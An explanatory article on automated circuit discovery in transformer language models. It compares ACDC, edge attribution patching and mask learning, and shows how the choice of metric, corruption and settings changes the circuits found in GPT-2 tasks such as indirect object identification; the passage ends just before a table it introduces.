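# How metrics, corrupted inputs and settings change the circuit that automated discovery returns

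## What goes into a circuit discovery run, and what comes out?

Automated circuit discovery is a group of methods for finding which parts of a trained neural network produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. The methods treat the network as a graph of connected components and search for a small part of that graph, called a circuit, that can still produce the behaviour when the rest is disabled. Researchers first found circuits through laborious manual inspection. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, and faster methods soon followed.

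Circuit discovery is appealing because if, say, 200 of 32,000 connections account for a behaviour, that is few enough for a person to study. But the circuit depends on several choices the researcher has to make before the search starts. Conmy and colleagues reported that their algorithms were very sensitive to the metric and to other settings.

### The transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A language model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would come next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers usually study, has 12 layers between input and output. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information from one token position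 to another, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

These components communicate through the residual stream, which is a running total. It starts as the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the input tokens. Each component reads the current total, computes something, and adds its output. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component i as

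y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(i−1)),

where y_0 is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of earlier components. Since the input is a plain sum, an experimenter can alter one term for one reader and leave it alone for all the others. Each such term is an edge. An edge can therefore run from the MLP in layer 0 straight to a head in layer 9, although the ordinary code of the model contains no separate wire between them.

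An attention head reads the stream through three inputs. The query and key inputs together set how strongly the head attends from one position to another, and the value input sets what it carries across. Researchers often count connections to the three inputs as separate edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small this way in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. A head in layer l (counting from 0) can read the embedding and the 13 components of every earlier layer, so it has 1 + 13l sources. These add up to 870 over the 12 layers, and 12 heads per layer with three inputs each give 36 × 870 = 31,320 edges. Each MLP can read the same sources plus the 12 heads of its own layer, which gives 1,014 edges across all the MLPs. The output reads the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs, which adds the remaining 157 edges.

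Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges for the same model, which is 432 more, or three for each head. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that the ACDC software counts some placeholder edges that their own library omits, which presumably explains the difference. Merging query, key and value reduces the graph to 11,611 edges.

Every edge can be in the circuit or out of it, so the finer graph has 2 to the power 32,491 subgraphs, a number with almost 9,800 digits. No method can try them all, so each takes a shortcut, and much of what follows depends on which one.

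### Indirect object identification and other tasks

The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such prompts. The model ranked the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. This gap, called the logit difference, is the usual measure of performance on the task.

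Wang and colleagues then traced the behaviour by hand, working back from the output, and found 26 attention heads in seven classes. They describe a simple algorithm that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", detect the repetition. Induction heads also detect it, but less directly, using the output of previous token heads. S-inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output.

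Two classes of head fit this account less well. Negative name mover heads lower the logit of the correct name. Backup name mover heads normally do little, but they take over the copying when the regular name movers are knocked out. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they knocked out all the regular name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

The published circuit is mainly a set of heads, with arrows between classes of heads. To compare it with an algorithm's output, Conmy and colleagues connected each member of one class to each member of the next, which gave 1,041 edges. They warn that this ground truth is not fully reliable, since people who find circuits by hand probably include some edges that do nothing and miss others that matter.

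A few other tasks recur in the literature. The greater-than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a two-digit number above 32. In the docstring task, a four-layer model without MLPs must complete a Python function's documentation with the name of the next argument. In subject-verb agreement, the model reads a phrase such as "The keys on the cabinet" and should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is".

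### One run, step by step

To find a circuit for IOI, a researcher first collects clean prompts, which elicit the behaviour, and pairs each with a corrupted prompt in which the relevant information is different or missing. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely completions. Wang and colleagues fill the three name slots with three unrelated names.

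This choice matters because the experiment can only find components that handle the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with its Italian translation locates components that register the language. The experiment misses components that behave identically on both prompts, however much the model relies on them.

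A run also requires a metric, a single number computed from the model's output. For IOI this is usually the logit difference, and for greater-than it is the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid years. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It works for any task because it compares the whole output with that of the intact model and doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers.

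The researcher also has to choose an ablation, which defines what it means to remove an edge. The edge's value can be replaced with its value on the corrupted prompt (resample ablation), an average over many prompts (mean ablation), or zero. The researcher also chooses a direction. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, while denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores it. The standard versions of the automated methods below use noising with values from the corrupted prompt.

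To score an edge, the software first runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the output of every component. It then runs the clean prompt with only that edge corrupted. Suppose the edge leads from head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), an S-inhibition head, to the query input of head 9.9, a name mover. The query input of 9.9 receives the corrupted output of 8.6, every other input that takes the output of 8.6 still receives the clean version, and the model computes the rest of its layers as usual. If the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 3.1 (invented numbers), the edge has an effect of 0.4 on that prompt. The edge score is the average effect over the sample of prompts.

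A selection rule turns the scores into a circuit, for instance by keeping the 200 edges with the largest scores. Hanna and colleagues then delete any component left with no incoming edges or no outgoing edges, since it can no longer pass anything along.

The last step is to test the circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring the metric again. This removes some 32,000 edges at once, a much harsher intervention than scoring, which removes one edge from an otherwise intact model. Edges that look useless individually can matter a good deal together, so the highest-scoring edges may not form a working circuit. It also helps to test on new prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues split their data for this purpose and say that earlier work evaluated its methods on the same examples used to find the circuits.

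### Four families of method

**ACDC** starts with the whole graph and works back from the output. At each component it ablates one incoming edge, looks at how much worse the metric gets, and deletes the edge for good if the damage is below a threshold τ. With KL divergence as the metric, the rule for deletion is

D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ,

where G is the full model and H is what remains of the graph so far. In one greater-than run Conmy and colleagues ended up with 68 edges. Each test takes place with the earlier deletions already in force, which means the order of visits is a setting as well as the threshold, and they report a case where the order affected the result. ACDC also needs a separate run of the model for every edge. That is tolerable for GPT-2 small but not for CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 3.88 million edges.

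**Edge attribution patching**, or EAP, replaces these experiments with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients. For an edge from u to v the estimated effect is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L.

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and ∇_v L is the gradient of the loss (the metric with its sign reversed, if higher is better) with respect to the input of v. The score multiplies how far the signal would move by how sensitive the loss is to small movements. The researcher then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores, so k sets the size of the circuit. EAP restricts the choice of metric. KL divergence from the intact model is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so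 its gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero.

**EAP-IG** (EAP with integrated gradients) deals with this problem and with a more general one. A gradient taken only at the clean prompt is misleading if the metric is flat nearby and falls away further on. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over m points on the straight line between the corrupted embeddings z′ and the clean embeddings z:

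(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m.

With m = 1, this is just EAP; Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. KL divergence becomes usable because most of the points lie away from the clean prompt. The number of points and the path are both new settings, and one variant interpolates between component activations instead of input embeddings. The selection rule can also vary. Hanna and colleagues use greedy search because they found that it gives more faithful circuits than taking the top-ranked edges.

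**Mask learning** uses training to choose which edges to keep. In Edge Pruning, the version by Bhaskar and colleagues, the model's weights stay frozen and each edge gets a trainable number z between 0 and 1. The component that the edge feeds into receives z times the clean signal plus (1 − z) times the corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers together to keep the KL divergence low, while a second term in the loss pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. After training, the method keeps edges whose z is above a cut-off, such as 0.5, and drops the rest. Unlike EAP, it accounts for how edges work in combination. Its settings include the target sparsity (or, in other versions, the weight of the penalty on size), the training schedule and the cut-off. Training also uses random numbers, so the seed may affect the result.

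### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The standard test of a circuit is faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the behaviour of the full model when everything outside it is ablated. Hanna and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′),

where b is the metric of the full model on clean prompts, b′ its metric on corrupted prompts, and m the metric of the circuit. Suppose b is 3.5, b′ is 0.5 and the circuit reaches 2.9. Its faithfulness is 2.4/3.0, or 0.8. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it does no better than the corrupted baseline. Values above 1 are possible, when the circuit shows the behaviour more strongly than the model does. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of performance.

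Other papers leave out the baseline. Wang and colleagues compare logit differences directly. Their circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovers 87%. KL divergence involves no ratio, and a perfect circuit scores zero on it.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that has two identical, separate circuits running in parallel and gives the right answer if either one works. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that includes only one leaves out half of what the model does. They therefore also require completeness, meaning that the circuit and the full model should stay similar when the same components are knocked out of both. If the first circuit is knocked out, the model still succeeds using the second, but an explanation that contained only the first has no components left. Minimality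 excludes unnecessary components by requiring each one to make a real difference, at least once some set of other components is removed.

Their own circuit passed the easier completeness checks, which used random subsets and whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found subsets for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, most of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, but failed even the easier completeness checks. Completeness is more demanding than faithfulness and less practical to test, because the number of subsets to check grows exponentially with the size of the circuit. Automated methods mostly report faithfulness and size.

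### Measuring the overlap of two circuits

The usual way to compare two circuits, A and B, is the Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = edges in both / edges in at least one.

Overlap runs from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. If two circuits have 200 edges each and share 100, half of each circuit appears in the other, but the union has 300 edges, so the overlap is only 0.33. To reach 0.8, they would have to share about 178 edges. A difference in size also lowers the overlap. A 50-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 200-edge one scores 0.25, even though the two do not conflict.

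A low overlap can still be far above chance. Two random circuits of k edges, drawn from a graph with |E| edges, share about k²/|E| edges on average. Dividing by the size of the union gives an expected overlap of roughly

k / (2|E| − k).

For two 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small, the overlap expected by chance is 200/64,782, or 0.003, which corresponds to little more than one shared edge. An overlap of 0.3 is about a hundred times that, but most of the edges in the union still belong to only one of the two circuits.

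### Why two circuits for one task may differ

Suppose two researchers both study IOI in GPT-2 small and their circuits have an overlap of 0.3. An overlap this low can have quite different causes, so it doesn't show that one of them made a mistake or that the model has no definite mechanism.

Two researchers who find different circuits may have asked different questions. The Louvre prompt and the Italian prompt should lead to different components, and both results can be correct. Other parts of the set-up can also change the question. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly determines the task, so a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit. To resolve a disagreement of this kind, researchers need to state more clearly what each circuit is meant to explain, rather than collect more data.

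Two runs that measure the same thing may still return different circuits because of estimation error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats circuit discovery as a statistical estimate. Each edge has a true average effect over all the prompts that count as the task, but a researcher estimates that effect from a sample and then applies a hard cut-off to decide which edges to keep. An edge whose true effect is near the cut-off can therefore be in the circuit for one sample and out for the next. Using more prompts reduces this noise, but not the systematic error of a method like EAP, which estimates effects from gradients. Reducing that error requires a better approximation or measuring each effect directly.

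Or the model may contain several circuits that answer the question equally well, as in the example of the two parallel circuits. This non-uniqueness would remain even with unlimited prompts and exact scores. A deterministic algorithm such as EAP hides it by returning the same 200 edges every time it is given the same inputs, even though a different set of 200 edges might pass the same tests.

In practice these causes mix, and some settings are hard to assign to just one. Raising the threshold gives a smaller circuit, which arguably changes the question, but it also changes which noisy scores fall near the threshold. Overlap alone does not show which cause is responsible. Méloux and colleagues note that large changes in a circuit under small perturbations are consistent with non-uniqueness but do not prove it. Better evidence would come from fixing the prompts, metric and ablation, adding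 data until the scores settle, and then testing both circuits on the same fresh prompts. If the circuits still differ and still score alike, noise is no longer a good explanation.

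## How does the output metric decide which parts count?

An edge score is a change in one number, the metric, so the choice of metric determines which output changes count. A part of the model can change the output and still score zero if its effect cancels out of the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the metric as an afterthought. They worry most about exploratory work, where researchers rank parts by effect size before they have a hypothesis to check the ranking against.

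### Three metrics on one small example

Write ℓ(t) for the logit of token t. The logit difference is

LD = ℓ(correct) − ℓ(wrong).

The probability of the correct answer comes from the softmax function:

P(correct) = exp ℓ(correct) / Σ exp ℓ(t), summed over all tokens t.

KL divergence compares two whole distributions,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) ln [P(t) / Q(t)],

where P is the output of the intact model and Q the output after the ablation.

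Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens: "Mary", "John" and one other. Part A of the model supports names in general, so removing it lowers the score of each name by 2. Part B suppresses "John", so removing it raises the score of "John" by 1.

| | Mary | John | Other | Logit difference | P(Mary) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Without A | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
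| Without B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.03 |

Removing A leaves the logit difference unchanged, lowers the probability of "Mary" by about 0.36, and gives a KL divergence of about 0.32. Removing B lowers the logit difference by 1 and the probability by about 0.06, and gives a KL divergence of about 0.03. A method that can keep only one part would therefore keep B under the logit difference and A under either of the other metrics.

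Each ranking is correct for a different task. If the task is to choose between the two names, A does not affect the choice, because it boosts both names equally. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, discuss this kind of part, an attention head that boosts every name, and argue that it does not belong in the IOI circuit. They prefer the logit difference because it cancels out the effect of such heads. But if the task is to continue the sentence as the model does, A is essential, since without it the other token is as likely as "Mary".

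The logit difference does not measure changes in any token other than the two chosen ones, or any shift that the two share. It can also rise just because the wrong answer's logit falls. Suppose the correct answer, "Mary", has a logit of 1 in the corrupted run and "John" has 4, giving a logit difference of −3, while the clean run has +3. A patch that breaks the output by setting every logit to 0 brings the logit difference to 0, halfway to the clean value, without restoring anything about "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately to catch this.

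Probability as a metric doesn't show which tokens gain what the correct answer loses. A drop of 0.1 in the probability of "Mary" counts the same whether "John" or "the" gains it. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. They regard logits as the more natural unit for a transformer. The residual stream is a sum, so a component that writes a fixed amount in favour of "Mary" adds about the same amount to the logit difference whatever the other components do (not exactly the same, because of a normalisation step before the output).

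KL divergence doesn't depend on which answer is right or whether a change helps or hurts. It measures changes across the whole output, including those unrelated to the task. It also weights each token by its probability in the intact model. "John" has a probability of only 4% there, so removing B produces only a small KL divergence.

### Parts that suppress the right answer

Some heads lower the logit of the right answer, as the negative name movers do in IOI. The logit difference gives a suppressor and an equally strong helper scores of equal size and opposite sign. Probability does not, because it cannot go below 0 or above 1 and changes little near either limit. In the three-token example, removing a part that lowers the "Mary" logit by 1 raises P(Mary) by 0.09, while removing a part that raises the logit by 1 lowers P(Mary) by 0.18. KL divergence gives both parts positive scores, 0.05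 and 0.08, so it detects the suppressor but does not show the direction of its effect.

The problem is worse in denoising, which starts from a corrupted run where the right answer's probability may already be close to zero. Zhang and Nanda used denoising on GPT-2 small. They replaced the second "John" with "Mary" in the corrupted prompts, then restored the clean output of one head at a time. The original answer's probability averaged 0.03 in the corrupted runs, so restoring a head could lower that average by at most 0.03.

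A head counted as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. When effects were measured by probability, the mean was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so a suppressor needed an effect of −0.027 or lower. Head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, scored −0.022 and was not detected. To pass, it would have had to lower the probability of "Mary" to about 0.003. Both logit difference and KL divergence detected it on the same prompts.

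Other corruptions leave the probability of the right answer more or less room to fall. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the embedding of the second "John", the right answer kept a probability of 0.13, and the probability metric found both negative name movers. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right answer's probability was only 0.0005 and the probability metric found neither, though the logit difference still could. A researcher who reports that a model has no suppressing heads for some task may therefore have missed them because the corruption had already pushed the probability close to zero.

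### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

The metric can also change which position in the prompt looks important. Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that language models retrieve facts mainly in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". Zhang and Nanda re-examined this idea in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. They corrupted the subject, then restored the clean MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers together, at one token position at a time. For each metric, they summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the total by the same sum for the subject's middle tokens.

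When the corruption replaced one subject with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the last token appeared 4.33 times as important as the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as important when measured by logit difference. With random noise on the subject's embeddings, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the choice of metric changed which tokens appeared more important. Zhang and Nanda found that probability favoured the last token with other window sizes too, and they confirmed the metric's influence in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

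The exponential in the softmax probably explains much of this. A patch that restores most of a logit gap can switch the output from one answer to the other and greatly raise the new answer's probability, while several patches that each restore a little of the gap may barely raise it. Nobody knows how much each of these tokens truly contributes, so the experiment cannot show which ratio is more accurate. It does show that effects that look sharply localised when measured in probability may look much more evenly spread when measured in logits.

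### Why plain EAP cannot use KL divergence

Plain EAP scores every edge zero under KL divergence, because the gradient of KL vanishes at the clean prompt. To see why it vanishes, let ℓ be the clean logits and ℓ′ the logits after some change. Substituting the softmax into the definition of KL gives

KL = ln Σ exp ℓ′(t) − ln Σ exp ℓ(t) − Σ P(t) [ℓ′(t) − ℓ(t)].

The derivative with respect to a single logit ℓ′(t) is

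Q(t) − P(t).

At the clean output nothing has changed yet, so Q equals P and the derivative is zero for every token. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input v of any component is

∇_v KL = Σ [Q(t) − P(t)] ∇_v ℓ′(t),

which is then zero as well, and so is every EAP score. In practice rounding errors may leave tiny non-zero scores, but a ranking based on them would be meaningless. The logit difference has no such problem: its derivative is +1 for the correct token and −1 for the wrong one, whatever the logits are.

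None of this means that small changes have no effect on KL divergence. They have an effect of second order:

KL ≈ ½ Var_P(ℓ′ − ℓ),

half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the clean probabilities. Halving a small change therefore cuts KL to about a quarter. A straight-line estimate at the bottom of this curve is flat, and plain EAP is a straight-line estimate.

The simplest way around the problem is to give EAP a task metric such as the logit difference, as Syed and colleagues do. EAP-IG also works, because it takes most of its gradients at points other than the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues use five points, the last of which is the clean input. That point contributes nothing under KL, so the score depends on the other four. Those four are blends of two prompts and correspond to no actual text, so the scores depend partly on how the model handles inputs unlike any in its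 training data. This is also true of EAP-IG with other metrics.

EAP-IG with KL is now common enough to serve as a baseline. For example, *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a new method against EAP, ordinary EAP-IG and EAP-IG with KL.

ACDC avoids the problem of a zero gradient because it ablates each edge and measures the actual change. Mask learning does use gradients, and the gradient of the KL term is also zero when every edge is fully kept. But the penalty on circuit size soon moves the masks away from that point, and the KL gradient is then no longer zero.

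### ACDC under KL divergence and under logit difference

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the docstring task with both metrics and compared the results with a circuit they reconstructed from earlier manual work on the same four-layer model.

| Circuit | Threshold | Edges | KL from full model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC with KL | 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
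| ACDC with KL | 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC with logit difference | 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Manual circuit | – | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the manual one. Both have a clearly negative logit difference, meaning that on average they give a wrong argument name a higher logit than the right one. The run that used logit difference as its metric returned a circuit that gives the right name the higher logit. That circuit also includes head 1.2, which the 34-edge circuit lacks and which the manual analysis had described as helpful but not essential.

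The runs do not isolate the effect of the metric, so it may not explain these differences. The logit-difference circuit is nearly three times as large as the 34-edge one, and the 258-edge KL circuit contains head 1.2 as well. The thresholds cannot be compared directly either, because one is measured in KL divergence and the other in logits.

For a fairer comparison, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold over a wide range and measured how well each method separated the edges of the manual circuits from all other edges. Their score, the area under the ROC curve, is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for random guessing. The task metric in the table is the logit difference for docstring and IOI, and the probability difference for greater-than. The mask-learning method is subnetwork probing, which keeps or drops whole nodes.

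| Method and metric | Docstring | Greater-than | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, KL | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| ACDC, task metric | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Mask learning, KL | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Mask learning, task metric | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

On docstring, the metric hardly matters. On the other two tasks, ACDC does far worse with the task metric, while mask learning does worse only on IOI. Small differences in this table mean little because the manual circuits are an imperfect standard, but the drop from 0.85 to 0.46 is large.

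When ACDC uses logit difference as its metric, it tries to make that difference as large as possible, even beyond the full model's value. Deleting an edge from a suppressing head improves the metric, so the edge is treated as worse than useless. Conmy and colleagues found small IOI circuits with logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model on their prompts. These circuits favor the correct answer more strongly than the model does, so they describe the model badly. ACDC did not recover the negative name movers at any threshold with this metric. It did with KL divergence, but only at a very low threshold that kept 443 edges, including edges of several heads absent from the manual circuit.

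Conmy and colleagues also tried having ACDC match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but this was unstable. During one run of an early version, the logit difference of the shrinking graph ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. When the logit difference is above the target, ACDC removes helpful edges that it would keep if the difference were below the target, so whether it keeps an edge depends on when it tests that edge. A third rule, which removed any edge that changed the logit difference only slightly in either direction, performed even worse on IOI.

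This experience led Conmy and colleagues to recommend KL divergence, while Zhang and Nanda, and Heimersheim and Nanda, trust the logit difference most. These recommendations conflict less than they seem, because they come from different procedures. Someone who patches one component at a time wants to know whether it helps or hurts, and by how much, on a scale where effects roughly add up. ACDC makes thousands of deletions in sequence and needs a metric that gets worse when the circuit overshoots the full model. EAP, which falls between these two procedures, ranks edges by the absolute size of their scores, so it can use the logit difference without discarding suppressors.

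KL divergence can also fail numerically. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, obtained infinite values with Pythia-160M, a small open model. In exact arithmetic, the softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, but a computer rounds very small numbers down to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens to e to the power −104. If Q(t) is zero and P(t) is not, the ratio in the formula is infinite, and one such token on one prompt makes the whole average infinite. Wu and colleagues had the same problem in 64-bit arithmetic. Their main results include only logit and probability differences, but they report that their experiments with KL led to qualitatively similar conclusions. Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits, without first computing the probabilities, should prevent most such failures.

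### Averages and ratios

Researchers usually report a circuit's performance as a share of the full model's, and this requires a decision about the order of two operations. Let F be the logit difference of the circuit on one prompt and M that of the model. One can average first and then divide,

ratio of means = mean(F) / mean(M),

or divide on every prompt and then average,

mean of ratios = mean(F / M).

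In an invented example with two prompts, the model's logit differences are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.5. The circuit is off by 0.4 on each prompt, too low on the first and too high on the second. These errors cancel in the ratio of means, which is 2.05/2.05, or 100%. The mean of ratios is 295%, because the individual ratios are 90% and 500%.

Wang and colleagues calculated the 87% they reported for their IOI circuit as a ratio of means. Miller and colleagues recomputed the score as a mean of ratios and got substantially higher percentages. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the scores) as wide as 50 percentage points and a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many single examples. They argue that a good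 circuit should have a low spread as well as a good average, because large overshoots on some prompts may cancel large shortfalls on others.

Wu and colleagues reply that the extreme values are largely harmless. They call the model's effect on a prompt Q, the metric on the clean prompt minus the metric on the corrupted one, and they score a circuit by its unfaithfulness,

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|.

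In one experiment, GPT-2 small had to choose a plural verb after phrases such as "The keys from the cabinets". Wu and colleagues ran discovery separately for each prompt, at a fixed size of about 826 edges, so that no circuit had to suit several prompts. Most circuits scored well, but one had an unfaithfulness of about 20. On the same prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, and some larger circuits had around 80.

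The worst scores tended to occur where Q_model was close to zero. The gap between circuit and model before division, however, was usually larger where Q_model was larger. A very large percentage therefore usually means that the effect in the model is weak, and the circuit's output may still be close to the model's.

A small denominator magnifies any given gap, and Wu and colleagues propose a mechanism, selective contribution scaling, to explain why the gap doesn't shrink in proportion to the effect. The most important edges score much higher on a prompt with a strong effect than on one with a weak effect, while the scores of the many minor edges hardly change. The minor edges therefore supply a larger share of the total on a weak prompt, and a circuit with a fixed number of edges leaves out more of that total. In both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, they found the correlations that this account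 predicts on subject-verb agreement, IOI and greater-than.

The reply explains the most alarming numbers well. If a circuit has a logit difference of 2 on a prompt where the model has 0.01, its score is 20,000%, which means little. The reply is less convincing about the interquartile range. GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name on IOI, usually by a wide margin, so near-zero denominators should be too rare to widen that range much. At the model's average logit difference of 3.56, 50 percentage points are about 1.8 logits.

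Selective contribution scaling could also widen the spread among ordinary prompts, but that variation would be real. A circuit of a given size would leave out a larger share of what the model does on some prompts than on others, which is close to what Miller and colleagues complained about. The evidence also comes from different circuits. Wu and colleagues tested circuits found with CEAP, their refinement of EAP-IG, whereas Miller and colleagues scored one that people had assembled by hand.

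Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of means for sets of prompts. Discovery methods already average edge scores over prompts, so they look for a circuit that accounts for the summed effect, and the ratio of means measures how much of that effect a circuit accounts for. It also equals the average of the individual ratios weighted by the size of the model's effect on each prompt, which keeps prompts with small effects from dominating.

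Its drawback is the cancellation that worried Miller and colleagues. In the example with two prompts, it gives 100% to a circuit that matches the model on neither. One remedy is to average the absolute gaps, so that the two misses don't cancel, and divide by the model's average logit difference, so that the weak prompt doesn't inflate the result. This gives 0.4/2.05, an error of about 20%.

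## How does the choice of corrupted prompt change the circuit?

A component whose output is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts scores exactly zero, so it cannot enter the circuit. Resample ablation replaces its output with an identical one, and EAP multiplies the gradient by the difference z′_u − z_u, which is zero.

The position of the change matters too. In GPT-2, each token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens, so all activations before the first changed token are the same in both runs, and nothing the model computes there can receive a score.

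### One sentence, four corruptions

The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Corruption | Corrupted prompt | What changes | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Which name occurs twice, and so the right answer | The first clause; the fact that some name occurs twice |
| Third name | When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to | Whether any name occurs twice | The first clause, with both candidate answers |
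| ABC | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | All the names, and whether any occurs twice | The grammar, the place and the object |
| Noise | The clean prompt, with random numbers added to the embedding of the second "John" | The identity of that token, which no longer matches any word | The first clause |

With the swap, the duplicate token heads point to "Mary" instead of "John". The induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads change with them, so all of these heads can appear in the circuit. A component that detects repetition of any name behaves the same way on both prompts, so it is left out of the circuit. With the third name, that component is included again because the corrupted prompt contains no repetition.

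These two corruptions also differ in strength. The third name reduces the logit difference from about 3.5 to about 0. The swap makes "John" the right answer, so the logit difference should fall to about −3.5. The swap's total effect is then twice as large, so a fixed threshold such as ACDC's will tend to keep more edges.

The swap, the third name and the noise all leave the first clause unchanged, so none of them can reveal the previous token heads, which act on the word after the first "John". The resulting circuit can contain induction heads without the previous token heads they depend on. It does show what determines where the name movers attend, because their query inputs at the end of the sentence change. But it doesn't show how they obtain the name "Mary", because that information enters through their value inputs at an early position, where nothing has changed.

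ABC prompts change every name, so the returned circuit can include every class of head in the manual circuit. Wang and colleagues chose them because activations taken from other IOI prompts would preserve whatever those prompts have in common, including the repeated name. But because ABC prompts change so much at once, a high score doesn't show whether a head tracks the names, their positions or the repetition. A component that detects that some name should follow "gave a drink to" is still left out, because ABC prompts also need a name there. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow changes for exploration, to help show what each component tracks, and wide ones for testing a finished circuit.

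Noise can reveal the same classes of head as the swap. But with noise, the corrupted activations come from an input that corresponds to no text, so a head's score may partly reflect how the model processes meaningless input.

### Replacing a token or adding noise

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones of the same length so that the corrupted prompt is as ordinary as the clean one. The standard deviation of their noise was three times that of the token embeddings, and this setting also affects the result.

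In the factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise, in line with the theory of Meng and colleagues. Under replacement, the peak was hardly noticeable with either probability or logit difference as the metric. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under replacement.

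This doesn't prove that noise exaggerates, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim that it does. When they repeated the comparison on simple arithmetic in GPT-J, replacement instead gave the sharper peak for addition and subtraction, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. No constant factor converts one method's results into the other's.

Their IOI experiment also compared the swap with noise on the second "John", averaging results over 500 prompts. In the table, + marks a head detected as helping the model and − marks one detected as hurting it, using the same two-standard-deviation criterion.

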